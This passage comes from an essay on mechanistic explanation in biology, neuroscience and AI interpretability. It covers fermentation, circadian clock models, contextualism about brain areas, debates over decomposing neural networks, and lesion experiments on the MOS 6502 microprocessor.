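| Parts neither help nor hinder one another | A molecule has the same mass whatever surrounds it | Most of the enzymes need the product of another enzyme to work on |

Whether a property is an aggregate can also depend on which parts we choose. Two flasks of juice make alcohol twice as fast as one, so the total rate is an aggregate of what the flasks do, but not of what the enzymes do.

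Buchner had in effect tried a rough version of the swapping test when he ground up yeast, destroying the spatial arrangement of the cell, and fermentation carried on. The organisation that matters here is chemical. Each enzyme acts on its own starting material in the mixture, so the pathway survives stirring and even grinding. Without knowing this, one could reasonably have inferred that organisation didn't matter, which fitted well with a single enzyme doing everything. An investigator has to know which kind of arrangement to disturb before she can conclude from such a test that a system is an aggregate.

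### Deciding which parts belong

A yeast cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule, and most of them have no direct role in fermentation. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for identifying those that do. A part and its activity belong to a mechanism if intervening on the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

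For example, the poison iodoacetate disables the enzyme that removes hydrogen from the half-sugars, and yeast treated with it stops making alcohol. Giving sugar to starved yeast starts fermentation, and the enzyme becomes active. The enzyme therefore passes both halves of the test for being a component of fermentation. A person's heart passes only one half of the test for being a component of reading. Stopping it would stop her reading, but giving her a word to read barely changes her heartbeat.

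The phrase "intervening on the behaviour of the whole" can mislead. Povich and Craver argue that a whole can't cause changes in its own parts, because it already includes them. A biologist who "changes fermentation" does so by changing the input, adding sugar or taking it away. In practice, the test consists of two familiar experiments. In one, the investigator disables a part and observes the whole, and in the other she runs the whole and records the part.

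Povich and Craver accept that passing the test is sufficient for belonging to a mechanism but not necessary. The walls around the pistons of a car engine stay the same whether the engine is running or not, so they fail the second half of the test, yet the engine couldn't work without them. Redundant parts fail the first half. Yeast has more than one gene for the enzyme that releases carbon dioxide, and when geneticists delete the main one, the cells make more of the enzyme from a spare and go on fermenting. The test would therefore exclude a gene that supplies most of the enzyme in normal yeast. A geneticist could disable both genes at once, but she would have to suspect that the spare exists. If she doesn't, and has to search among 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test.

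Povich and Craver report a different test, proposed by Couch, on which something is a component if it is a non-redundant member of some set of contributors that is sufficient for the behaviour, even if other sets would also do. Piston walls pass, because an engine without them wouldn't run. So does the main gene, because some sufficient set contains it and leaves out the spare. However, the test seems too generous, since it is hard to see how it excludes background conditions such as the bolts that hold the engine in the car. Harinen and Romero instead count something as a component if it lies on the causal route from the mechanism's starting conditions to its end. That includes an enzyme whether or not the cell has a spare, but it is unclear whether a wall that never changes would count.

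None of these tests shows what a part does. An enzyme can pass all of them before anyone knows which reaction it catalyses.

### Parts in densely connected networks

In fermentation, biochemists could at least assign each enzyme its own reaction. The last part of *Discovering Complexity*, "Emergent Mechanism", covers systems where such assignments are in doubt, and the book's ninth chapter is about "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks. The book concedes that the heuristics can rest on a false assumption, and this concession applies most strongly to these systems.

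A memory network can be a mechanism even though none of its memories can be localized in a part smaller than the network. Suppose that a small network stores three patterns and that each of its units can be +1 or −1. A standard way to store the patterns is to connect every pair of units, adding 1 to the connection's strength for each pattern in which the two units agree and subtracting 1 for each pattern in which they differ. All three patterns then contribute to every connection, which has a strength of +3, +1, −1 or −3, and cutting any connection slightly alters the recall of all three. The network is still a mechanism, because its units and connections produce the recall, and anyone who knows all the strengths can calculate what it will do.

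Bechtel replies that real systems with many connections are often less uniform than this. In macaque monkeys, Felleman and Van Essen identified 32 brain regions that process vision and roughly 300 sets of connections among them, about a third of those possible. Most of these run in both directions. Even so, recordings from single cells suggest that different regions deal with colour, shape and movement, which supports Bechtel's claim that densely connected parts can still be specialised. But the number of connections doesn't measure their strength, so it leaves open whether the regions are nearly decomposable, as the rooms of Simon's building are.

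Bechtel's other example is an artificial network built by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto in 1991, which contained three separate networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond to each input. The task was to report either which letter appeared or where it appeared. During training, one network learned to report locations and another, with an additional layer of units, learned to identify letters. Bechtel stresses that nobody had engineered this division of labour. But the designers had supplied the three networks in advance, so the experiment shows that training can assign tasks to existing modules, not that a network without modules will form them.

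Neither example shows how far the heuristics extend. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that neuroscience already contains good explanations that violate both heuristics.

### Recomposing a clock

Feedback creates another difficulty, even when every part has a clear role. Bechtel (2011) argues in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* that describing a mechanism in words as a sequence of operations is not enough, because positive and negative feedback can produce complex behaviour over time. He wants researchers to combine decomposition with recomposition, often in a mathematical model. One of his main examples is the circadian rhythm, the roughly 24-hour cycle in the activity of cells and animals.

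In fruit flies, a gene called *period* is copied into messenger RNA, from which the cell makes the protein PER. PER enters the nucleus and shuts down its own gene. Once the PER has broken down, the gene starts up again. This sounds like an explanation of a rhythm, but it would describe a thermostat equally well, and the amount of PER might simply settle at a level where production balances loss. A simplified version of a standard model shows what makes the difference:

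dm/dt = a/(1 + rⁿ) − m

dp/dt = m − p

dr/dt = p − r

Here m is the amount of messenger RNA, p the protein outside the nucleus and r the protein inside it. The number a sets the maximum rate at which the cell copies the gene, and n sets how sharply PER shuts the gene down. Time is in units of the average lifetime of a molecule, which for simplicity is the same at all three stages.

These equations always have a steady state, with m, p and r all equal. The question is whether the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Let g be the percentage by which production falls when r rises 1 per cent above its steady level. From the first equation,

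g = n rⁿ/(1 + rⁿ)

so g is always smaller than n. Small disturbances change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ satisfies

(λ + 1)³ = −g

If g is less than 8, every solution has a negative real part and the disturbance dies away. If g is more than 8, the disturbance grows into a sustained cycle. The clock therefore needs an n greater than 8, which means a very sharp response. Close to the threshold, one cycle takes 2π/√3, or about 3.6 lifetimes, so a 24-hour rhythm needs molecules with a lifetime of about 6.6 hours.

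If PER acted on its gene without the separate step of entering the nucleus, the exponent 3 would become 2, and disturbances would die away however sharp the response was. With four stages, g only has to exceed 4, and with five, about 2.9. Two-stage and five-stage loops both fit the description "a protein shuts down its own gene", but only the five-stage loop can sustain oscillations. If a biologist measured n at about 4, she would know that the three-stage account was missing something, perhaps further steps between the gene and its repressor.

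Ablation would be a poor way to study this clock. In the three-stage model, removing any stage stops the rhythm, so an experimenter could argue that the rhythm is located in whichever stage she removed first.

A model like this explains more than a curve fitted to the flies' activity would, because its terms stand for things that happen in the cell. Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, defend this reading of equations with a well-known model of predators and prey, whose four terms stand for the births of prey, the prey that predators eat, the growth of the predator population and the deaths within it. They add that the terms have to correspond to real biological processes. Reproducing the rhythm isn't enough to show this correspondence, since many different feedback loops can be adjusted to run at 24 hours. The recomposed model becomes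 strong evidence when biologists have measured the lifetimes and the sharpness of the response separately, and the model then produces the rhythm without further adjustment.

### The same strategy for neural networks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism. Most methods for explaining AI decisions answer a narrow question, such as which parts of an image influenced a particular classification. Kästner and Crook doubt that such answers can be combined into an account of how the whole system works. They instead recommend decomposition, localization and recomposition, and think a small group of researchers has already shown that these can work.

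Their main example is InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies images. For each neuron in the first five layers, Chris Olah and colleagues generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families that respond to features such as colour contrasts, lines and curves. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. The network detects small edges, combines them into short pieces of line, builds these into longer lines and rough curves, and then combines those into curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

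The neurons might still have been responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves, so Olah and colleagues showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The neurons responded to those too. One of the researchers then built a network with the described structure, setting the weights by hand, and found that it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

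Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the proposed account would probably have failed if it were wrong. That seems right for curve detection. Matching responses alone would not be enough, since two differently wired circuits can give identical outputs, but the researchers had also read the structure from the original weights and checked the individual neurons. In the terms used for the two gates, they had reached the fourth grade of knowledge, a recomposed model, but only for a circuit in the early layers. InceptionV1 as a whole is meant to name what is in a photograph, which the hand-built circuit can't do.

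Some of the benefits don't require a full recomposition. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and Kästner and Crook say that this finding made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

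Kästner and Crook also answer the worry that neural networks can't be decomposed. They reply that the useful parts need not be neurons or layers, and may be patterns spread across many of them. Such patterns can recur, as when a network contains the same curve detector in many orientations, so a researcher need not examine billions of parameters one at a time. They add that full access to the network gives researchers an advantage over neuroscientists. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and say that researchers can only find out how decomposable a given network is by seriously trying to decompose it. This is sensible, but it makes their optimism depend on the results of those attempts. One well-understood circuit for curves is modest evidence that the rest of InceptionV1 can be decomposed, and weaker evidence that language models can.

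Researchers hope more broadly to understand small pieces of a network in isolation and combine the explanations into an explanation of the whole. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the field's method as matching neurons and circuits to pieces of an algorithm that people can understand, and then building up from those matches. Because the pieces interact, their explanations cannot simply be added together. An explanation of the curve detectors has to include how later layers use their output, or it won't connect with an explanation of how the network recognises a wheel.

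The pieces also have to come from compatible ways of dividing the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field is looking for mechanisms, but they reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. Researchers who extract features from a language model find more or fewer of them depending on their settings, and a single feature at one setting may split into several at another. Williams and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because biologists also describe an organism at several levels and choose the one that suits their purpose. That is reasonable for explaining a single behaviour, but anyone who wants to combine many explanations has to work out how the coarse features used in some relate to the fine features used in others.

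Small errors in describing a system's pieces matter more as the number of pieces grows. Suppose a network needs 100 pieces to produce an answer, the description of each is right 99 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the assembled description will be right only about 37 per cent of the time, even though a researcher who checked the descriptions one by one would find almost nothing wrong.

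## The case against fixed parts, from contextualists and holists

A part studied in isolation may do something different when it goes back into the system, so an accurate description of it can stop being true. Biochemists who studied fermentation seldom had this problem, since an enzyme catalyses much the same reaction in a flask as in a cell. Neuroscientists face it constantly, and some philosophers think it makes much of what brains do impossible to explain in terms of their parts.

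Silberstein and Chemero argue against the claim, defended by several mechanists in 2011, that every explanation of a biological system must ultimately rest on a mechanism. A single counterexample would refute this claim. Silberstein and Chemero hold that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, although Bechtel and Richardson had presented them as rules of thumb that can fail. They then argue that systems neuroscience, which studies how large groups of nerve cells work together, contains explanations that violate both, on any nontrivial reading of the two terms. Mechanists can either stretch the word "mechanistic" to cover these explanations or admit that biology contains counterexamples.

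Silberstein later extended the argument in a chapter that adds "2.0" to the title of his paper with Chemero. A mechanist might reply that the parts only seem to drop out because network models ignore them. Silberstein answers that the problem lies in the biology, since what a part does depends on its surroundings, and the organisation of the whole limits what its parts can do. If mechanists instead gave up the requirement that explanations decompose and localize, little would distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other account of causes or change over time, and the claim that biology explains by mechanisms would become trivial.

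Holists, as their critics call them, accept that brains have parts, such as cells, transmitters and patterns of firing. They hold that parts explain some, but not all, of what a brain does.

### Schizophrenia and the shape of a network

One phenomenon Silberstein and Chemero have in mind is schizophrenia, which they class as a disorder of connectivity. Zednik (2018), a mechanist, reviews the research on it in *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience* but draws the opposite conclusion.

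In 2006 Uhlhaas and colleagues compared electrical recordings from patients and healthy people during perceptual and cognitive tasks. The rhythms of different brain regions were less synchronized in the patients. Other teams turned such recordings into graphs, with a node for each recording site and a link between any two sites whose activity was correlated. They found that the patients' graphs were less "small-world" than those of healthy people.

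A small-world network combines high clustering with short paths, as a ring of 20 nodes can show. Suppose each node is linked to the two nearest nodes on each side. Half of the possible links among any node's neighbours exist, so the clustering coefficient is 0.5. Crossing the ring takes up to five steps, and the average distance between two nodes is 2.9 steps. If we add two links straight across the ring, at right angles to each other, the average distance drops to 2.3 steps, while the clustering coefficient drops only to 0.46.

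Researchers can't rewire healthy brains to find out whether the change in network shape causes the loss of synchrony, so they rewire simulated networks. Kitano and Fukai found in 2007 that small-world networks were more likely to synchronise than other kinds, especially across long distances. This suggests an explanation in which the brain's network becomes less small-world, distant regions stop synchronising, and the symptoms follow.

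This explanation matters to a holist because it assigns no operation to any region and relies only on how the regions are connected. Swapping the labels on all the nodes would not change the clustering or the path lengths.

The explanation is far from established. Zednik points out that the simulated networks resemble brains only loosely, and that at least one simulation seems to show synchrony increasing as the network becomes less small-world. Silberstein and Chemero can accept this, because their argument only requires that such an explanation be good if it is true. A graph that leaves out what the regions do might explain why they lose synchrony. But as swapping the labels shows, it can't explain why a patient hears voices instead of, say, losing her balance.

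The case against fixed parts is still current. Tarchi (2026), in *Disrupted Emergent Properties of the Brain in Schizophrenia*, suggests that imaging studies may need to measure how a distributed system integrates information, rather than focus on connections between particular areas.

### Atomism, holism and contextualism

In *Getting over Atomism*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston accepts most of what holists say about the brain but rejects their conclusion. He thinks they rely on a rarely stated premise, which he calls atomism. Atomists hold that scientists can specify what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and should explain the system from those fixed functions, never the reverse. Atomists can allow for background conditions, such as a muscle fibre needing an attached hand in order to move it. But they think a change in the background can only stop a part from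 doing its job, not give it a different one.

Burnston reconstructs the holists' reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If a system can be decomposed, atomism is true of it.
2. In a complex system, what a part does varies with context, with the timing of its interactions and with the structure of the network, so atomism is false.
3. Therefore the system can't be decomposed.
4. Mechanistic explanation requires decomposition, so it fails too.

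He accepts the second step and agrees with holists that mechanists can't give up decomposition, but he denies the first step. On the view he calls contextualism, a brain is decomposable if scientists can say what each part does in a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes. A part may have many functions, and the division of labour may differ between contexts.

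A majority gate is a simple part of this kind. It takes three signals and puts out 1 when at least two of them are 1. It acts as an AND gate for the first two signals if the third stays at 0, and as an OR gate, which puts out 1 when either or both are 1, if the third stays at 1. An engineer who finds such a gate in a machine, with its third signal coming from elsewhere in the machine, can't tell whether it is working as AND or OR until she knows what the rest of the machine is doing. Once she knows that, she can say exactly what the gate contributes.

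An atomist could object that the gate does only one thing, which is to take a majority. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so for this gate the disagreement is only about wording. But whether a real part has any such unifying description is a factual question.

Burnston's main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long treated as a processor of motion. Recordings from monkeys show that it also represents depth. Its activity predicts the animals' judgements of depth, and experimenters can alter those judgements by stimulating it. MT represents the depth of objects that aren't moving, so the depth signal isn't a by-product of the motion signal. Anatomists can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part either, because 94 per cent of its cells respond to both.

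Burnston sees no single description that covers motion, distance and the slant of surfaces and still distinguishes MT from its neighbours. Other philosophers have proposed more abstract descriptions, in which an area always performs the same transformation on whatever signals it receives. Burnston argues that these fail to capture how much the functions vary. He has a good case for MT, but it rests on nobody having found the right description yet, and someone still could.

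### One group of cells, two tasks

Burnston suggests that multiplexing could explain how a part of the brain changes its function. In multiplexing, the same cells carry different signals depending on how their firing lines up with a background rhythm. This rhythm comes from the summed electrical activity of a large group of neurons, typically around 10,000 or more.

Suppose a cell fires ten times whether the eye sees something light or something dark, so counting spikes can't tell the two apart. Suppose also that nine of the ten spikes fall on the peaks of the rhythm when the scene is dark, but only one does when it is light. A group of cells that responds only at the peaks would then receive nine spikes for dark and one for light, and a group that responds only in the troughs would receive the opposite. Radio engineers do something similar when they send several programmes through the same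 air on different carrier frequencies.

In 2012 Canolty and colleagues tested whether this kind of coordination changes with the task. They recorded from cells in the motor cortex of monkeys that had learned to reach for a target with an arm and to move a computer cursor through an electrode that picked up signals from the same cells. The relation between a cell's firing and the background rhythm followed one pattern during reaching and another during cursor control, and each pattern returned when the monkey went back to that task. Burnston concludes that the same cells have two functions, which scientists can easily assign once they know the task.

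The philosopher Charles Rathkopf argued in 2018 that large interactive systems need a "completely distinct explanatory strategy", which uses measures of the whole network instead of descriptions of its parts. A second study, by Watrous, Ekstrom and colleagues, applied such measures to memory. Volunteers drove around a virtual town and then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. The same three brain regions synchronised for both kinds of question, at 1 to 4 cycles per second for place and 7 to 10 for order. The medial temporal lobe, one of the three, was the network's main hub in both tasks. Prefrontal areas were more central for order, and parietal areas for place.

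Watrous and Ekstrom proposed from these results that the medial temporal lobe coordinates the slow rhythm, while areas of the cortex retrieve the particular items remembered. The network measures therefore led them to a decomposition, whereas Rathkopf's argument would lead us to expect them to do without one. This is why Burnston thinks complexity alone can't show that decomposition fails. He thinks it shows that atomism is false, but that investigators still have to find out whether the parts have distinct functions within each task, and he doesn't claim that they always will.

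Burnston acknowledges that most of his evidence is correlational. The rhythm may switch the cells from one function to another, or it may change because something else has switched them. He also cites two experiments that manipulated synchrony directly. One disrupted the synchrony between two brain regions in mice and impaired the animals' ability to store memories. The other used weak electrical currents to push two regions of people's brains out of step, which interfered with choices about value. These experiments are good evidence that synchrony matters, but impairing a function by disrupting synchrony doesn't show that the rhythm selects which function the cells perform. Better evidence for multiplexing would come from imposing the rhythm of one task during another and finding that the cells took on the function they have in the first task.

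### When contexts multiply

Contextualism could become impossible to refute, because whenever a part does something unexpected, a contextualist can posit a new context and assign the part another function. Burnston considers the worry that this would leave only a "hodgepodge of single cases".

Contextualism stays informative if each part ignores most of what could vary. This is close to Simon's idea that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, applied to contexts. For a system with 100 parts, an atomist needs 100 descriptions, one for each part. If ten conditions can each be on or off, such as whether an object is moving or whether the animal is paying attention, they can combine in 1,024 ways, so a contextualist could need 102,400 descriptions. But if each part is sensitive to only two of the ten conditions, four descriptions per part are enough, or 400 in all, together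 with a note of which two conditions matter to each part.

In line with this, Burnston advises researchers to look for both the changes of context that alter a part's function and those that don't. MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so for that function a researcher can treat moving and stationary objects as one context. But she has to discover this by experiment, and in a context nobody has tested, the existing entries are only a reasonable first guess.

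A rule that shows which function a part will have next would be much better than a list. The majority gate is easy to understand because its third signal provides such a rule. In a later paper, *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Burnston makes finding these rules a test of his position. He holds that a context-sensitive system can be explained mechanistically so long as scientists can discover the mechanisms by which it recognises a context and reorganises itself. This standard is demanding, and contextualism would fail it if scientists could not find those mechanisms.

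It could fail through a regress. The signal that sets the gate's function may come from another gate whose own function depends on a third, and so on. The philosophers Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raised this problem, and Burnston treats it as an empirical question about each system. He suggests two ways the regress might stop in the brain. Moments when the background rhythm is weak may clear one arrangement before the next begins, and a group of highly connected hub regions may determine which network becomes active. He admits that both ideas need more work.

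de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, think the instability goes deeper. They call it weak contextualism when the functions of brain parts vary with the task. On strong contextualism, the division into parts varies too, so that two tasks may require two different maps of the brain. In the table of parts and contexts, the rows would then change along with the entries, and a researcher could no longer ask what the same part does in both tasks.

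Some of the evidence De Wit and Matheson review supports only the weaker view. In one experiment, people in a scanner watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles, and the responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted towards the target. The regions changed function, but the experimenters measured the same small blocks of brain in both conditions, so the result doesn't show that the boundaries between parts moved. De Wit and Matheson also argue that finer divisions won't remove the problem, since even in the roundworm *C. elegans* a single neuron can take part in sensing or in movement, depending on what the animal is doing. They still want mechanistic explanations, so long as these specify the context at every level.

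### Whether a network model describes a mechanism

Zednik accepts all of the holists' examples but argues that mechanistic explanation covers them. Mechanists have always defined a mechanism by its organisation as well as its parts, and a network model describes organisation. In the research on schizophrenia, brain regions are the parts, their interactions are the operations, and the small-world arrangement is their organisation. Simulations then test what difference the arrangement makes. Likewise, an engineer who explains the difference between the half adder and the series circuit by their wiring is still giving a mechanistic explanation.

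Craver, a leading mechanist, objects that many of the graphs in these models don't depict a mechanism at all. Their nodes are electrode sites or one-millimetre cubes of tissue, which researchers chose for convenience. Their links are correlations, which can arise between two regions that never interact if a third drives both. Zednik replies that such graphs are "mechanism sketches", rough drafts that later work can correct. He adds that researchers who try to measure causal influence in the brain often rely on much the same statistics.

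This is a fair defence of correlations as evidence, but it works less well for the cubes. A researcher can complete a draft that leaves out some of the working parts, but she has to start again if it divides the brain in the wrong places. Zednik also concedes that nobody yet knows which regions are involved in schizophrenia or what they do, so the claim that there is a mechanism here is, for now, partly a prediction.

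The dispute between Zednik and the holists is partly about the word "mechanistic". Both sides could agree that the brain has regions, that the regions interact, and that their arrangement affects how well they synchronise, yet still disagree about whether to call the resulting explanation mechanistic. That disagreement would make no difference to any experiment. Silberstein has accused mechanists of keeping the word while quietly adopting his view, and Burnston wrote his later paper partly to show that the disagreement goes beyond the word. Several of the questions that divide the two sides do have factual answers.

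| Question | Word or fact? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is an explanation mechanistic if it cites only a network's arrangement? | Word | A decision about how to use the term |
| Does an arrangement have the same effect whatever its components do? | Fact | Comparing networks with the same arrangement and different components |
| Do regions have distinct functions within a single task? | Fact | Disabling or stimulating each region during that task |
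| Can scientists find what changes a region's function? | Fact | Triggering the change without changing the task |

### The same argument about neural networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar case about AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for what it does. They regard large AI models as complex systems, with countless weak and nonlinear connections, and argue that scientists don't study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the air.

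Most interestingly, Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if an advanced model could be explained in terms a person can hold in mind, it could probably have been far smaller in the first place. Its weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. A short explanation also has to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

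The weather comparison supports choosing larger parts, but not doing without parts. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into larger parts, such as fronts and air masses, and explain storms by how these interact. The argument about size is stronger, though it applies to explanations of a whole model. A few sentences can be enough to explain a single circuit, such as the curve detectors of InceptionV1. A complete account of a language model might be a library of such descriptions, too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, as biochemistry is. The point about unusual cases applies even to small circuits. A half adder with its AND gate stuck at 0 still gets three of its four sums right, so a description that left the gate out would look nearly perfect.

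Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record up to May 2025, and some of their examples are more telling than others. One of the less telling examples is the saliency map, a picture meant to show which parts of an input mattered most to a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. That is a serious fault in the method, but saliency maps don't describe the network's parts.

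Two other examples bear directly on fixed parts. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different collection of text it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A contextualist would say that these results refute atomism about neurons and circuits but not decomposition. That seems right, but it offers limited reassurance to anyone relying on the explanation, because the researchers found the limits of the context only by testing outside it.

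In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a small number of features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This result is evidence about how useful one method was for one purpose, and it doesn't show that the models have no parts worth finding. But it is a reasonable argument about where to spend research money, and much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott want is a change in spending.

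They recommend starting from higher-level properties instead. In representation engineering, their preferred approach, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that studying components in isolation reveals much less than studying how they are organised. But redundancy could produce the same result, and a redundant part may still have a specific function.

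Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism is misplaced because mechanisms exist at many levels, and the lower ones are no more real or important than the higher ones. A pattern spread over thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism, just as a single neuron can. If researchers can change a model's honesty by strengthening such a pattern, they have found a part that affects the whole. Whether to call the work "mechanistic" is then a question of terminology.

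Williams and colleagues also deny that studying behaviour is an alternative to studying mechanisms. An investigator has to describe a behaviour carefully before she can look for what produces it, and the ways it fails help her choose between possible mechanisms. Biologists already work this way. According to *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024), cell biologists often begin by identifying the relevant context within the cell, which then guides how they break a phenomenon down into molecular parts. An investigator can therefore work from the top down, as Hendrycks and Hiscott advise, and still arrive at a decomposition.

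Hendrycks and Hiscott also make the factual claim that detailed knowledge of a model's smaller parts will add little to our ability to predict and control it, especially in unusual cases. The existence of mechanisms at many levels doesn't show that this claim is wrong. To show that, researchers would have to use the smaller parts to predict some unusual behaviour that they couldn't have predicted from the larger patterns.

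Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single true decomposition, and that the right division of labour depends on what the researcher wants, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their view resembles contextualism, but Burnston thinks the right division depends on what the system is doing.

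A decomposition chosen to suit an investigator's purposes can still be wrong. In Simon's building, her purposes determine whether she needs one thermometer per room or one for the whole building, but they don't determine where the walls are. Similarly, one team may describe a language model with a single coarse feature while another splits that feature into five finer ones, and both descriptions may be useful. But if the coarse feature really consists of the five, suppressing it should change the model's behaviour in the same way as suppressing all five together, which researchers can test by running both experiments.

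## What lesions and recordings revealed about a fully known microprocessor

Researchers who think they have explained a brain, or part of a language model, usually have no correct answer to check their explanation against. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002), a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, suggested trying biologists' methods on a machine that engineers already understand. His example was an old broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

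Lazebnik's imaginary biologists buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, evidently the aerial, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds radios that play without this object but need a graphite one, which is named the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The switch sets the context, as the third signal does in a majority gate, so each camp was right for one switch position.

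Once the biologists have catalogued everything, they can repair a radio with a visibly burnt-out component. They probably can't repair one with several components out of tune, because poor tuning doesn't change how the components look or how they are connected. Lazebnik thought engineers do better because they describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language, which lets them recognise an amplifier, for example, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. He also argued that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one.

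Lazebnik's story is only a thought experiment, and the biologists fail because he wrote it that way. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story, in which neuroscientists compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers. They learn to diagnose the fault from patterns of activity, but they still don't know how a computer works.

### A chip with a known answer

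In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out experiments of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Enthusiasts had dissolved its packaging, photographed the silicon and worked out how all the transistors were connected. Their simulator calculates the state of every transistor and wire accurately enough to run the original Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each.

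"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" takes as its standard of success the account that computer science students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on other parts of the chip. These include registers, which hold one byte (eight binary digits) each, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and the cycle repeats. The modules are made of smaller parts. The arithmetic logic unit, for example, contains an adder for whole bytes, built from one-digit adders that each add two binary digits and any carry. Those adders are made of gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

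Jonas and Kording started near the top of the four grades of knowledge. They had the list of parts, the rule that each transistor follows and the wiring, and the simulator combined these into a model that predicts what the chip will do with a new program. But the model describes the chip transistor by transistor. It doesn't identify an adder or a decoder, and an engineer needs both to explain how the chip works.

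### Wiring and single lesions

Jonas and Kording had already designed an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by their connections. When they applied it to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, it separated transistors that store a digit, transistors that mostly invert a signal, and transistors that control transfers between the registers and a shared data line. They found this unimpressive because the chip physically has only one type of transistor. That seems a little harsh, since identical parts can have different roles and the algorithm sorted some of them by role correctly. But it did not show that the groups together make up registers, or what a register is for.

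For the lesion study, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| One or two | 385 |

The last figure comes from subtraction. Jonas and Kording count 200 transistors that stop two games and 186 that stop one, a total of 386, so one of their figures must be off by one. They also describe "removing" transistors, although they forced each one permanently on. As the AND gate in the series circuit showed, a part stuck at 1 can do different damage from a part stuck at 0, so forcing the transistors off might have produced different counts.

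Some transistors stop only Donkey Kong when disabled, but they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", though a researcher might be tempted to call the parts "Donkey Kong transistors" if the chip were a brain.

The half adder shows how the mistake comes about. Suppose its AND gate is stuck at 0, and all three games use the half adder while they start up. Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1, but the other two games only ever add 0 and 1. Then only Donkey Kong fails, although the gate supplies the carry in all three games. The lesion shows that Donkey Kong needs the gate. Saying that the gate is *for* Donkey Kong makes a claim about every other program the chip could run, and the experiment tested only two of those.

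With only three games, a transistor will often look specific to one of them when it isn't. Suppose each game independently has a 30 per cent chance of needing a certain transistor during start-up. The chance that exactly one of the three needs it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or about 44 per cent. With 30 games, the chance that exactly one needs it is about 0.03 per cent.

### Parts that back each other up

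The 1,565 transistors whose lesions did no harm are no easier to interpret. Some may matter only after the first picture has appeared. Others may have backups. Suppose two parts, P and Q, produce the same signal and feed it into an OR gate. If P is stuck at 0, Q still supplies the signal, and vice versa, so lesioning one part at a time makes both seem unimportant. If both are stuck at 0, the signal is lost and the device may stop working. But if P is stuck at 1, the OR gate always puts out 1 whatever Q does, so the backup protects only against a part being stuck at 0.

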